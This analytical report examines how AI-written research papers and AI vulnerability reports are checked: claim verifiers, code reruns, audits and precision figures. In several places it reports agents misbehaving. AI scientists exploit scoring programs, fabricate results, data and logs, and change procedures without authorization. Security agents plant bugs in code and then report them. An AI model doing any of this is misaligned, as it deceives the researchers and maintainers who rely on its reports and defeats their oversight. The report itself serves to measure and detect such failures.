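| Citation | A publication in a scholarly database | A language model judges whether the abstract supports the sentence |
| Number | A recorded output | The number in the sentence must be close to the number in the record |
| Method | The code | The description must overlap with the wording of the experimental log |
| Conclusion | The numbers and methods that support it | No separate rule |

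Finally, the system corrects or removes the claims that failed and deletes the tags. A reader therefore needs the underlying files as well as the paper to trace a claim to its evidence.

Across 15 papers, the verifier found 639 numerical claims and matched 627 of them (98%) to the experimental log. Most of the other 12 were mistakes in reading the text, such as treating the size of a graphics card's memory as a result. But the check accepts differences of up to 5%. If the log recorded a classifier's accuracy as 91% and the paper reported 93%, the claim would pass, since 93 is only 2.2% more than 91. The headline score is checked separately, but in many papers the secondary numbers also differ by only a point or two.

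Meng and colleagues also designed an audit for finished papers from any system. It has four parts:

- Score verification reruns the submitted code and compares the result with the score in the paper.
- The check for specification violations has five language-model judges vote on whether the code breaks the rules of the task, for example by exploiting the scoring program.
- Reference verification looks up every publication in scholarly databases.
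- The check of method against code has language models judge whether the paper describes the algorithm that the code implements.

They applied it to 75 papers, produced by five AI scientists that each tackled five computer systems problems three times. The score check excluded one problem because its scores depended on the hardware.

| System | Scores reproduced | Papers breaking task rules | References that do not exist | Methods matching the code |
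|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

DeepScientist's row is the best argument for checking more than the score. Eleven of its scores reproduced, but only five of its papers described the method correctly, so at least six papers with reproducible scores described a method that the code did not implement. A check that only reran the code would have accepted those six.

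A record can also explain a failed rerun. One paper by The AI Scientist v2 reported a score of 25.39, but the submitted code scored 22.79. The higher score came from a side experiment in which the system had removed part of its method to measure that part's effect. The system had given its writing model the results of every stage, and the model used one from different code. The same thing happened in three other papers, although in one of them the wrong number was worse than the right one.

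The comparison between systems needs some caution. Google's team designed both ScientistOne and the audit, so ScientistOne's top result is unsurprising. The team also had to adapt the other four systems to the benchmark. It attributes most of The AI Scientist v2's rule violations to a mismatch between that system's instructions and the tasks, and advises readers to exclude that system from comparisons of rule-breaking and methods.

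ScientistOne's audit results look slightly better than its papers warrant. In one task, a program had to rearrange a table so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier computation. The scoring program counted rows and characters but did not check that values stayed in their columns. Three systems, including ScientistOne, independently found that they could raise their scores by moving values into the wrong columns. Only AI-Researcher's version received enough votes from the five judges to count as a violation. Two judges noticed DeepScientist's, and one noticed ScientistOne's. People confirmed the violations that the audit reported, but nobody searched systematically for ones it had missed.

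The table-rearranging task also shows how unlimited attempts can do harm when the scoring program has an exploitable gap. When the team raised the number of scored attempts per search from 100 to 500, the share of solutions that an auditor flagged for gaming the score rose from about zero to about 70%.

In the one ScientistOne paper that failed the method check, the system described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called one. Meng and Pfister quote the phrase in the announcement as an example of the competing systems' writing, but the research paper attributes it to ScientistOne.

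Selective reporting can pass all four checks. If a system tries a hundred solutions and reports only the luckiest, its score reproduces, its references exist and its method matches the code. This matters more for a claim that a method will work on new data than for the systems problems, where the goal is a good solution to a known problem. ScientistOne's files could presumably show how many attempts it made, but the audit does not cover them.

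### Runs that finish but test the wrong thing

A record of what happened is easier to judge against a statement of what should have happened. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes ABE-Ralph, a system in which an agent tries to reproduce a published machine-learning paper under a written contract. The contract lists the paper's claims, datasets, baselines, required components and metrics, along with limits on computing time. For a paper on finding passages that answer a question, the contract lists two datasets and requires the new method to beat keyword search on three measures. For one of these measures, the expected score is 0.78 and the accepted range is 0.73 to 0.80.

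The system tried to reproduce 30 well-known papers. Its execution rate was 93%, but only 13 runs (43%) counted as faithful reproductions. The other 17 each had at least one of five faults, and many had several.

| Fault | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The core method or comparison is missing | 5 | The agent never ran the older image generator that the new one was supposed to outpace |
| The agent changed the procedure without authorization | 6 | All nine runs on simulated robots crashed, and the report claimed success from a simpler pole-balancing task |
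| The experiment is too small to test the claim | 4 | An image classifier that depends on large-scale pretraining lost to older designs because the agent trained it only on a small dataset |
| The results have the wrong name | 2 | The file said "acc" where the checking program expected "accuracy" |
| Some experiments are missing | 16 | The agent tested a summarizer for long documents without the main collection of long documents |

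The small image experiment's result is true of small datasets, but the original paper's claim was about large ones. The experiment could be repeatable, and anyone who reran it would then see the older designs win again and might wrongly conclude that the paper was mistaken.

Some of the faults are more serious than others. A misnamed file has no bearing on the science, and a dataset may be missing only because time ran out. According to the case descriptions in Yu and colleagues, five of the 17 runs with faults had only these two kinds. The other twelve, or 40% of all runs, had a problem with the method, the procedure or the scale.

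The number of clean runs may also be too high, because the algorithms in the appendix check less than the main text describes. In the main text, the first check compares the new numerical results with the original ones, the second compares the code and logs with the paper's claims, and the third compares the structure of the code with the original algorithm. In the appendix, the first check only looks for the expected names in the results file, and its outcome does not affect the final decision. The second has a language model read the agent's own report, and the third looks for certain named components in the main program.

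A language model wrote the example contract, so a misreading of the original paper could carry over into every later check. The agent also receives the contract, including the expected scores. XBOW, by contrast, gives its testing system only a hash of the canary, so an agent cannot pass by repeating what it was told.

### Trying to break the claim

A contract works when there is an earlier paper to copy. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) propose a "falsification-first standard" for new findings, under which a result is incomplete until it comes with the best attempt to refute it. They argue that agents that write software improve because each version of a program either works or fails, but an agent that analyses a fixed set of medical data has no such test. It can keep changing the analysis until a pattern appears, and only a new experiment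 can show whether the pattern is real.

To illustrate this, they gave two agents the same US health survey. They told Agent A to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and Agent B to find no such connection. The agents had to use defensible methods but could choose which people to include, which other factors to adjust for and how to define the outcome. Each agent produced the result it was told to find. The table gives the difference in depression score for each additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D, converted to the same units.

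| | Estimated difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 |
| Agent B | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 |

Rerunning Agent A's analysis would give −0.045 every time, and a complete set of evidence links would lead to a real calculation. An attempt to refute the result could go further by changing the sample or the adjustments to see whether the effect remains, or by looking for a different explanation, such as sick people spending less time in the sun.

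However, the two results conflict less than they appear to. Agent B's interval includes Agent A's estimate, so Agent B's analysis was too imprecise to rule out the effect Agent A reported. "No evidence of a connection" was a fair description of Agent B's result, which does not show that no connection exists.

Fa and Culjak suggest that the agent that made a claim should also act as its critic, and that journals should encourage reviewers to set their own agents to break the claim. An agent that picks its own refuting experiments can pick easy ones. Agents that wrote their own success checks for Java exploits, for example, often passed without reaching the flaw. A reviewer's agent has the opposite incentive, and if agents can easily produce support for almost any claim, they can easily produce objections too. Agent B was in effect such a critic, and it produced the null result it had been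 told to find.

Even honest critics will sometimes reject true claims. If each of 20 independent checks has a 5% chance of rejecting a true claim, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. So someone has to decide in advance how to combine the results. POPPER, a system that Fa and Culjak discuss, does this with e-values, which measure the evidence against the assumption that there is no effect. A system can multiply the e-values from successive tests, provided each is valid given the earlier ones. If there is no effect, each e-value averages at most 1, and the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however many tests the system runs.

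This limits false alarms from chance, but it does not ensure that a test is relevant. In an example from POPPER's error analysis, an agent may find a real statistical association for a gene in one type of blood cell and wrongly treat it as evidence of regulation. POPPER also works only with existing databases, so it cannot run the new experiments that Fa and Culjak consider decisive.

One way to reduce the critic's freedom is to run every defensible analysis and report them all. With three ways to select the sample, four sets of adjustments and two definitions of the outcome, there are 24 analyses of the vitamin D data. Agent B's result looks unusual if 22 of them show the effect, and Agent A's looks unusual if only two do. People still have to agree on which analyses are defensible, preferably before anyone sees the results. In machine-learning research, it is often easier for an agent to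 test a claim on fresh data. For an artificial task like the one with colored shapes, it can generate as much data as it needs.

### Who writes the log?

An agent that invents a result can also invent the log entry that supports it. The false reports to curl included debugger sessions that had never happened. Linking each sentence in the reports to a line in those sessions would not have made the reports true.

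Several of the checks described above depend on records that agents helped to write. In ScientistOne, the agent that develops the solution also keeps the experimental log, and the Claim Verifier compares the paper's numbers with that log. If the log is wrong, incorrect numbers could still pass the check. Meng and Pfister mention a read-only record of the scoring program's raw output, which would be harder to falsify. The audit reran the code to check the headline scores, but not the secondary numbers.

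Luo and colleagues' detection results also depend on accurate logs. Some faults were rare or absent in the systems' real projects, so the researchers planted them in the code and edited the logs to match. They acknowledge that their methods may miss faults that never appear in a log.

Keeping the record outside the agent's control helps. Ruiying Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, describes agents that mark tasks as complete when required files are missing or the run has failed. Chen's system accepts a task as complete only after finding those files in MLflow, a separate program for tracking experiments. This catches missing evidence, but MLflow stores whatever values the experiment's code sends it, and the agent may have written that code. *Audit-Grade Harness for Agent-driven Scientific Computation Workflows* proposes a log of every action the agent takes and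 a verifier that starts without the agent's conversation history and can run on a different model.

A log of actions may leave out the reasons for them. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, points out that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped, and recommends keeping a short record during the work. Such a record could show that an AI suggested the research question, which no rerun could reveal, but it relies on people to write it honestly.

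Rerunning logged experiments can also check the log itself. If an agent invented one in ten of its logged runs, a random sample of 20 would include at least one invented run about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9^20). The sample should cover runs the paper leaves out as well as those it reports. It cannot include runs that never reached the log, so the program that starts each run should number it before the agent sees any result. A missing number would then show that a run was left out of the log.

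## How far checking reduces false vulnerability reports

Few dispute that rerunning an agent's evidence removes some false vulnerability reports, but it is much harder to say how many. Published precision figures range from under 10% to 100%, and each depends on which findings were judged, who judged them and what they counted as real. Changing any of these can move the figure for the same tool by tens of percentage points.

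### Scanners that only read the code

Many scanners look for vulnerabilities without running the program. In Semgrep's 2025 test, Claude Code had a precision of 14%. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison of eleven tools on 24 active open-source projects and modules. Seven of the tools used language models, including Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and four were conventional scanners. Of the 6,442 warnings the researchers sampled, 5,896 were false, a precision of 8.5%.

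The researchers used Codex to help judge the warnings and checked samples of its verdicts by hand. Codex was also one of the tools under test, so it may have repeated some of its own mistakes as a judge. Results also varied widely. In the best results for each language, only 9% of the warnings were false for C and C++, and 32% for Java, so the overall figure of 8.5% mostly reflects the tools that produced the most warnings.

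Running the code would probably have exposed many of these errors. In 3,734 cases, a tool had misclassified a point in the program, for instance by treating a harmless operation as a dangerous one. In another 861, it had not followed the code through enough surrounding functions. An attack based on either mistake should normally fail.

False reports can be measured more cleanly on small test programs with known answers. In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) ran four conventional scanners on the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 short Java programs. Of these, 1,415 contain a planted flaw and 1,325 are safe. At least one scanner flagged more than 92% of the safe programs. One safe program stores a visitor's input under one name and a fixed text under another, then runs a command containing only the fixed text. CodeQL and Semgrep, two of the scanners, still warned that an attacker could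 control the command.

Xiong and Zhang then gave the flagged programs to language-model agents, which could explore the code but did not have to demonstrate an attack. The best combination of agent and model reduced the false positive rate from 92% to 6.3%, or from about 1,219 false alarms to about 83. Precision would have risen from 54% to 94% if no real flaws had been discarded. Some agents did discard real flaws, so the true gain is smaller.

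Slightly more than half of these programs contain a flaw, far more than in ordinary software. If only one in a hundred did, a false positive rate of 6.3% would give a precision of about 14%, as in the calculation about rare diseases. Even so, if a model can remove most false alarms by reading, a reproduction gate has to do better to justify the extra work.

The results also depend on the model. Xiong and Zhang found that agents helped stronger models such as GPT-5 but did little for weaker ones. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) reports "disastrously low accuracy" for models run on a local server, including llama3.1, a 2024 model.

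Conventional scanners can appear more precise when a warning can count as real without a working attack. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) reports a precision of 82% for CodeQL and 74% for Semgrep on a random sample of projects written by language models. A human expert read the flagged code and accepted a warning if the code matched the standard definition of the weakness. The expert was supposed to consider whether an attacker could reach and exploit the flaw, but did not have to demonstrate an attack. Code written by models may also contain more textbook mistakes than mature open-source projects do, which could raise the scanners' precision.

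Better instructions can help an agent that only reads code. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes agents that first work out what each part of a program is for and what its users are allowed to do. Another step produces a list of likely problems, and agents with no memory of that step then audit each one and must give a realistic attack and the exact lines of code. Security researchers check the results by hand and have reported more than 80 vulnerabilities this way, one of which let anyone sign in to the messaging system Rocket.Chat with any password. These reports show that the method finds serious flaws, but its precision depends on how many of the agents' other findings the researchers rejected.

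### Confirming reports that are already true

*AXE* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) screens reports that identify a suspected weakness and its location in the code. Its agents receive this information, the source code and a running copy of the web application. One agent plans the attack, another looks things up in the code, and a third sends the requests. A separate program then checks for the expected effect, such as a changed database record. If the attack fails, the planning agent revises its approach and tries again.

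In a test on 40 known critical vulnerabilities, AXE confirmed 12 (30%) in at least one of five runs. A single agent with the same information confirmed seven, and earlier systems that had neither the code nor the report confirmed four.

Sajadi and colleagues also followed AXE's written instructions for each of the 12 in a fresh environment, and 11 worked. In the remaining case, the attack had succeeded, but the report included different steps from the ones that had worked. A gate therefore needs to rerun the evidence package that maintainers will receive, even if it has already detected a successful attack.

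All 40 vulnerabilities were real, so the 30% is a measure of recall. The experiment can't tell us how many false reports AXE would have accepted, or how much it would raise the precision of a scanner. It does show how little a failed run proves. Suppose AXE never accepts a false report and confirms 30% of real ones. If a report has an even chance of being real, a failed run lowers that chance only to 41%:

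(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.41

Sajadi and colleagues therefore advise sending unconfirmed reports to a person. Their agents ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and a current one would probably confirm more. But the researchers had worked out each flaw's location from official patches and advisories, which is better information than most scanners provide. In a separate case study with vaguer warnings from Semgrep, AXE confirmed one known flaw and found an exploit for another flaw that the developers had fixed without announcing it.

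### What companies did with XBOW's reports

XBOW's bug bounty campaign has the advantage that the software's owners judged the findings. By mid-2025 XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 findings through HackerOne, and it published their status. Owners had resolved 130 and marked another 303 as triaged, which here mostly meant that they had acknowledged the problem but had not fixed it. They had marked 208 as duplicates, 209 as informative and 36 as not applicable. Another 158 were new or awaiting review.

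That leaves 886 findings with a verdict. Their precision depends on what one makes of the duplicates and the informative reports.

| What counts as real | Real findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved or triaged | 433 of 886 | 49% |
| Resolved or triaged, with duplicates left out of the total | 433 of 678 | 64% |
| Resolved, triaged or duplicate | 641 of 886 | 72% |
| Everything except "not applicable" | 850 of 886 | 96% |

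A duplicate may well describe a real flaw, but it gives the owner nothing new to fix. According to XBOW, many of the informative reports concerned issues that a program's policy excluded, such as cache poisoning or flaws in another company's software. The validator may have been right about the effect in these cases, although the owner had no use for the report. It is plausible that the attack worked in close to 96% of the reports, but 49% told the owner about a new problem that the owner accepted.

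XBOW also writes that program owners confirmed every submission as a real security issue, but its own figures contradict this. XBOW's team had closed most of the 36 "not applicable" reports itself.

These outcomes reflect human review as well as the validators. XBOW's security staff reviewed every finding before submitting it, to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools, but XBOW does not say how many they rejected. If they rejected very few, the validators were nearly as precise as the table suggests, but if they rejected half, the validators were much less precise.

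### Thousands of candidates, far fewer reports

Microsoft's scanning system, codenamed MDASH, combines reading code with running it. According to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026), its agents first map the ways an attacker could reach the code and then look for suspicious places. Other agents argue for and against each finding, and a further step merges duplicates. Finally, the system tries to build and run an input that triggers the bug, but this is possible only for some kinds of bug, so some findings can get through without a run.

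Microsoft tested MDASH on a private practice driver with 21 planted vulnerabilities. It found all 21 and reported no false ones, but 21 correct findings in one program are too few to establish a precision of 100%. Even if the findings were independent, a false share of up to 13% would be compatible with this result at 95% confidence. The driver also has far more vulnerabilities for its size than ordinary code.

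In the autumn of 2026, Microsoft and GitHub tried the system on six open-source projects, including the image-processing software ImageMagick and the web framework Express. Thousands of raw findings became 99 reports, according to GitHub's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026). According to the 商傳媒 news report *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers checked the remaining findings by hand and worked out fixes. They spent about two days on each project.

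If "thousands" means at least 2,000, no more than one raw finding in twenty became a report. The rest were not necessarily false, since the duplicates among them may have described real bugs. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported vulnerabilities, and 14 of those fixes were in official releases. So the maintainers considered at least 56% of the reports worth acting on. The remaining 44 may be false, unimportant or still waiting to be handled.

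Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, published more detailed numbers for scans of its own code in *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026). The company says its agents sometimes edited the source code to make an exploit work, then reported the bug they had created. Each confirmed finding therefore needs a proof of concept that runs as a test against the untouched code. The agent must also say who the attacker is and which security boundary the attack crosses. Ordinary code checks that the files named in the report exist, and a separate agent tries to disprove the claim.

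Of 20,799 raw candidates, about 12,057 (58%) passed this stage. Cloudflare added findings from another system, bringing the total to 13,841, and had a different model review them. The review removed 5,442 duplicates and 1,154 findings that belonged elsewhere or posed little risk, which left 7,245 for the engineering teams.

The drop from 20,799 to 7,245 includes more than false reports. Duplicates make up 82% of what the later stage removed, and the earlier stage also dropped duplicates and set aside plausible findings that needed manual reproduction. Cloudflare says its validator now rejects 11% of candidates, down from 40%, and attributes the change to giving the agents better background information. If that 11% refers to the same pool as the 58% that survived, the validator had disproved only about a quarter of the candidates lost at the validation stage.

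Models and ordinary code made nearly all of these decisions, and Cloudflare does not report how many of the 7,245 findings its engineers accepted. When its agents repair a bug, Cloudflare looks for a test that fails before the repair and passes afterwards, which is a patched counterfactual. Publishing its data on how many findings fail this check would allow a comparison with Chen's audit, where most signals persisted on the repaired version.

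### Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic has published the largest set of figures. The main counts on its dashboard of 2 November 2026 refer to different groups of findings.

| Count | Findings | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | One of six outside security firms tried to reproduce the issue |
| Valid | 6,009 | The firm judged the bug real |
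| Reported after outside review | 1,862 | The maintainers received a report on a finding that a firm had confirmed |
| Reported directly | 3,225 | The maintainers received a report without the outside check |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | The maintainers replied |
| Patched | 629 | A fix appeared after the report |

The firms judged 94.2% of the reviewed findings valid (6,009 of 6,376). The figure is useful because people outside Anthropic tried to reproduce each issue, although Anthropic had engaged them to do it. A finding counts as valid if the bug exists, even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it (a "won't fix" finding). Anthropic relies on the firms' verdicts because it learns what the maintainers think only after reporting, and it cautions that the firms may sometimes be wrong.

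The 94.2% also does not apply to all the candidates. Anthropic puts serious findings first, so the 6,376 are not a random sample. From the counts alone, the share of all candidates that are real could be anywhere from 16%, if none of the other 31,590 are real, to 99%, if all of them are.

The figure also does not cover most of the reports that maintainers received. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 (63%) went to maintainers directly, in some cases because they had asked for unreviewed findings. According to the dashboard, these reports may contain false positives. More than 4,000 findings that the firms had confirmed are not among the reports. Some were duplicates or already known, and others were waiting because Anthropic and the firms lacked the capacity to report them.

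Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), covers 1,752 reviewed findings that Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. The reviewers, nearly always from outside firms, judged 1,587 (90.6%) valid. They confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) under a stricter definition that also required high or critical severity.

The firms probably disagree with Claude's severity ratings more often than they appear to in the November dashboard, where they confirmed 96% of the high and critical ones. The dashboard shows severity ratings only for findings that Anthropic has reported, and Anthropic reports the most serious ones first, so findings that a firm had downgraded would often be missing.

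In the May update, Anthropic also used the 62.4% rate to predict that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 findings Claude had rated high or critical would be confirmed at that level. This is correct only if the 4,450 findings still awaiting review are confirmed at the same rate as the 1,752 already reviewed.

Patches are a more independent test, because a maintainer has to think a bug is worth fixing. Anthropic calls them a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one. The 629 patches amount to 12% of the reports. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cites a much lower count of 217 patches by Garrity of VulnCheck. Part of the gap may come from fixes that maintainers release without a public advisory, which outsiders can easily miss.

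Both numbers give only a minimum for the share of findings that are real. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic also stopped counting its own duplicates in November, which shrank the denominator and raised the patched share without any more bugs being fixed.

The security company Trail of Bits publishes a similar count for its own open-source work, but precision is even harder to calculate from it. Its *Issues found* lists 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases. Projects have merged fixes for 466 (23%), and another 213 fixes are awaiting a decision. The remaining 1,357 are all labeled "reported + confirmed", and the total includes reports closed during triage.

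### Which comparisons are sound

Much of the elevenfold difference in precision between the 8.5% that Li and colleagues measured and Anthropic's 94.2% could exist without any reproduction, because the two figures also differ in the models, the software, the choice of findings, the judges and the definition of "real".

Anthropic's 94.2% is the share of findings that the firms reproduced, so it measures how accurate the findings were before this check rather than how much the check improved them. Reproduction removed only 367 findings, or about one in 17, because most were already valid. With the scanners in Li and colleagues' study, a perfect check would have removed more than nine in ten warnings. How much checking improves precision depends heavily on the agent that produces the findings, so one system's result can't simply be applied to another.

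Fix rates are also hard to compare across programs. Maintainers had fixed 56% of the reports in the Microsoft and GitHub pilot but 12% of Anthropic's. Six projects took part in the pilot, and its reports came with checked suggestions for a fix. Anthropic sent its reports to 680 projects, mostly without the outside check. Better findings may explain some of the difference, but the maintainers' willingness and the help they received may also have contributed.

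Comparisons are much safer within one study, where the same judge applies one standard to the same findings. Xiong and Zhang made such a comparison, although their agents did not have to run an attack. Oke and colleagues did the same for web attacks, and Gezgin and colleagues for Java proofs of concept. Both sets of experiments give good reason to distrust an agent's own verdict, but they don't measure how many false reports about new flaws an independent rerun would remove. A study that measured this would first need to define what counts as "real", since curl's maintainers accepted only five of 45 findings that came with reproducers.

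### The missing experiment

To measure how much a check reduces false reports, researchers would have to compare results for the same candidates with and without it. They could draw 1,000 unfiltered candidates at random from an agent's output and run the check on all of them. People who know the software would then judge whether each candidate is a real vulnerability, without knowing which had passed.

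| | Reviewers: real | Reviewers: not real |
|---|---|---|
| Gate accepted | 216 | 24 |
| Gate rejected | 84 | 676 |

The gate raises precision from 30% (300 of the 1,000 candidates are real) to 90% (216 of the 240 that pass are real). Existing pipelines rarely provide the figures for the bottom row, because people seldom review what a gate has rejected.

The comparison should also include a simpler filter that accepts the same number of findings. Suppose a model that only reads the code picks its best 240 candidates, and 200 of them are real, a precision of 83%. Running the evidence would then have added seven percentage points, and most of the improvement from 30% could have been achieved without it.

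Keeping the reviewers blind is difficult, because they can infer from a log of a successful attack that the candidate passed. They could first judge each claim from its description and a working copy of the software, and see the log only after recording a verdict. If they often changed their minds after seeing it, the log would be useful as evidence for maintainers as well as a filter. They should also record separately whether the bug exists, whether it is a vulnerability under the project's rules and whether it is new, since these distinctions mattered a lot in the XBOW outcomes.

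METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has done something similar for software patches. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers reviewed AI-written patches that had passed an automated test. For the main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected the patches that failed. To check this, it had maintainers review a further 31 patches for 27 issues, and found one issue where the test had wrongly failed valid work. With so few issues, the true share of such cases could be as high as 19%, but vulnerability gates lack this kind of evidence.

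At curl's rate of 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, a full experiment judging 1,000 candidates would take 1,500 to 12,000 hours. A smaller one would still help. If Anthropic asked its outside firms to review 200 randomly chosen candidates from the 31,590 remaining, it could estimate the share of real bugs among all 31,590 to within about seven percentage points.

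## How much fabricated research re-execution can catch

If the code for an AI scientist's paper is public, anyone can run it and compare the output with the number in the paper. Unlike checking a vulnerability report, this doesn't require consulting a threat model. A matching number shows only that the code can produce it, and the code may not carry out the experiment that the paper describes.

*FabScore* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that checks AI-generated papers one number at a time. The tool found 1,479 fabricated results in 144 papers. The researchers attributed only about 21 of these to a conflict with a rerun.

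### Four stages and six verdicts

FabScore gives a paper and its code to a coding agent, which first lists every numerical result in the tables and the results section, along with the figures. Each item is a claim. The agent leaves out settings, such as the batch size, and statements without a number, such as "significant improvement".

The agent then reads the code without running anything. It may find a conflict with the paper, such as code that trains a different model or a saved log that records a different score. It can also accept a claim at this stage if the code and saved results support it. For a figure, the agent has to find the underlying data, not just a saved image.

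The agent runs code only for claims it could not settle by reading. It takes these one at a time and looks for the smallest command that could settle each one. If a file is missing, it first tries to regenerate the file with the project's own code. It gives every claim one of six verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Verified | The code, saved results or a new run support the claim |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from the data in the paper |
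| Experiment fabrication | The code carries out a different procedure |
| Result fabrication | The data and procedure match the paper, but the number does not |
| No code files | Nothing in the files relates to the claim |
| Insufficient evidence | Some files relate to the claim but do not settle it |

The last two verdicts count as unverifiable. To reach a verdict of fabrication, the agent has to find something that contradicts the paper, so missing code is not enough. If a claim has several faults, the agent records only the earliest, in the order data, experiment, result. For example, if a classifier was trained on made-up data and its accuracy was computed with the wrong formula, the agent would record only data fabrication.

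An unintentional bug in an accuracy formula is enough for a verdict of experiment fabrication. A claim can also be marked "verified" from a saved log alone, so some verified claims come from experiments that were never rerun.

### Five sources of papers

Chen, Zhao and colleagues drew their papers from five sources, including a 2024 version of The AI Scientist; MLR-Agent, a simple research agent from 2025; Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as the main author, though people could help; and FARS (Fully Automated Research System), from 2026.

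Across all 6,978 claims, FabScore verified 50.0%, found 28.8% unverifiable and classed 21.2% as fabricated. The sources differed enormously.

| Source | Papers | Claims verified | Claims unverifiable | Claims fabricated | Papers with a fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 30 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 30 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
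| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS | 30 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

The accepted conference papers look much better than the rejected ones if one compares fabricated claims, 11.7% against 53.6%. Much of that gap comes from claims that FabScore could not check. Among the claims it could decide, 37% were fabricated in the accepted papers and 64% in the rejected ones:

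accepted: 11.7 / (11.7 + 19.8) ≈ 0.37

rejected: 53.6 / (53.6 + 30.0) ≈ 0.64

The difference between accepted and rejected papers is also uncertain. Sixteen of the 27 accepted papers contained a fabrication, compared with 22 of the 27 rejected ones. If acceptance were unrelated to fabrication, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in seven.

In MLR-Agent's row, half the papers contain fabrication and half the claims are fabricated. If its papers contain similar numbers of claims, nearly every number in the affected papers was fabricated. By the same reasoning, only about a third of the numbers in The AI Scientist's affected papers were fabricated. A missing experiment would explain MLR-Agent's pattern, because every number in the paper depends on it. The AI Scientist's pattern looks more like separate mistakes in an experiment that did run.

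### Templates, models and plans

Code templates may explain part of the difference. The 2024 version of The AI Scientist tests an idea by editing a working program with fixed datasets, so it doesn't have to find data or build an experiment from scratch. FabScore found no data fabrication in its papers. MLR-Agent has no templates, so when an idea is too hard to implement, it has no working experiment to fall back on.

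FARS has the lowest rate. Chen, Zhao and colleagues suggest this may be due to better models and a design with several cooperating agents. However, the five sources differ in year, models, templates, topics and amount of human help, so the comparison can't show which of these matters most.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) held more of these factors constant by giving three agents the same 13 computer science topics and the same short guidelines, with no templates. Each agent wrote 39 papers, and two of the researchers compared every paper with its files. They found mismatched results or settings in 5% of the papers by Codex with GPT-5.4, 31% of those by Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and 77% of those by Kimi Code with K2.5, so the choice of agent alone can change the mismatch rate about fifteenfold.

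The agents' plans may have contributed to their fabrication rates. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, about 13 per paper, but spent the least time, about four hours per paper from start to finish. Codex planned about six experiments and often presented its papers as pilot studies, so it had committed to less work that it could fail to do. But 41% of its papers had too little evidence for their claims, so a low fabrication rate doesn't rule out rather weak research.

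Human reviewers have also checked FARS's papers against their code, logs and raw outputs. According to *FARS* (2026), 21 of 282 reviews (7.4%) mentioned fabricated results, and 16.7% recorded a formal integrity violation. These figures are closer to FabScore's 10% of papers than to its 0.4% of claims. An average FARS paper has about 45 claims, so one fabricated number hardly changes the share of claims that are fabricated, even though a reader may rely on that number.

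### What a rerun would have caught

FabScore reports 1,479 fabrications: 99 of data, 1,174 of experiments and 206 of results. Chen, Zhao and colleagues had a language model sort each group by cause and published the percentages. We can convert these to approximate counts to estimate how many fabrications rerunning the code alone would have caught.

| Cause | Fabrications | Would a rerun expose it? |
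|---|---|---|
| Simulated or hard-coded values replace part of the experiment | 524 | Usually not |
| The code uses a wrong formula or measure | 282 | Usually not |
| The code skips or reorders steps that the paper describes | 221 | Usually not |
| The number conflicts with a saved log or result | 177 | Probably, if the saved result is right |
| Made-up data replaces real data | 64 | Usually not |
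| The code has a bug, or names a wrong or missing model or dataset | 107 | Sometimes, because the run may fail |
| The number conflicts with a rerun | 21 | Yes |
| Other causes | 83 | It depends |

The 21 claims that conflicted with a rerun make up 10.2% of the result fabrications but only 1.4% of all fabrications. These figures understate what reruns can catch, because FabScore's agent reads the code first and can settle a claim without running anything if it finds a log that contradicts the paper. One FARS paper reported an improvement of about 10 percentage points, while its results file recorded 2.2. A rerun would probably have exposed this too, but FabScore counts it as a conflict with a saved result.

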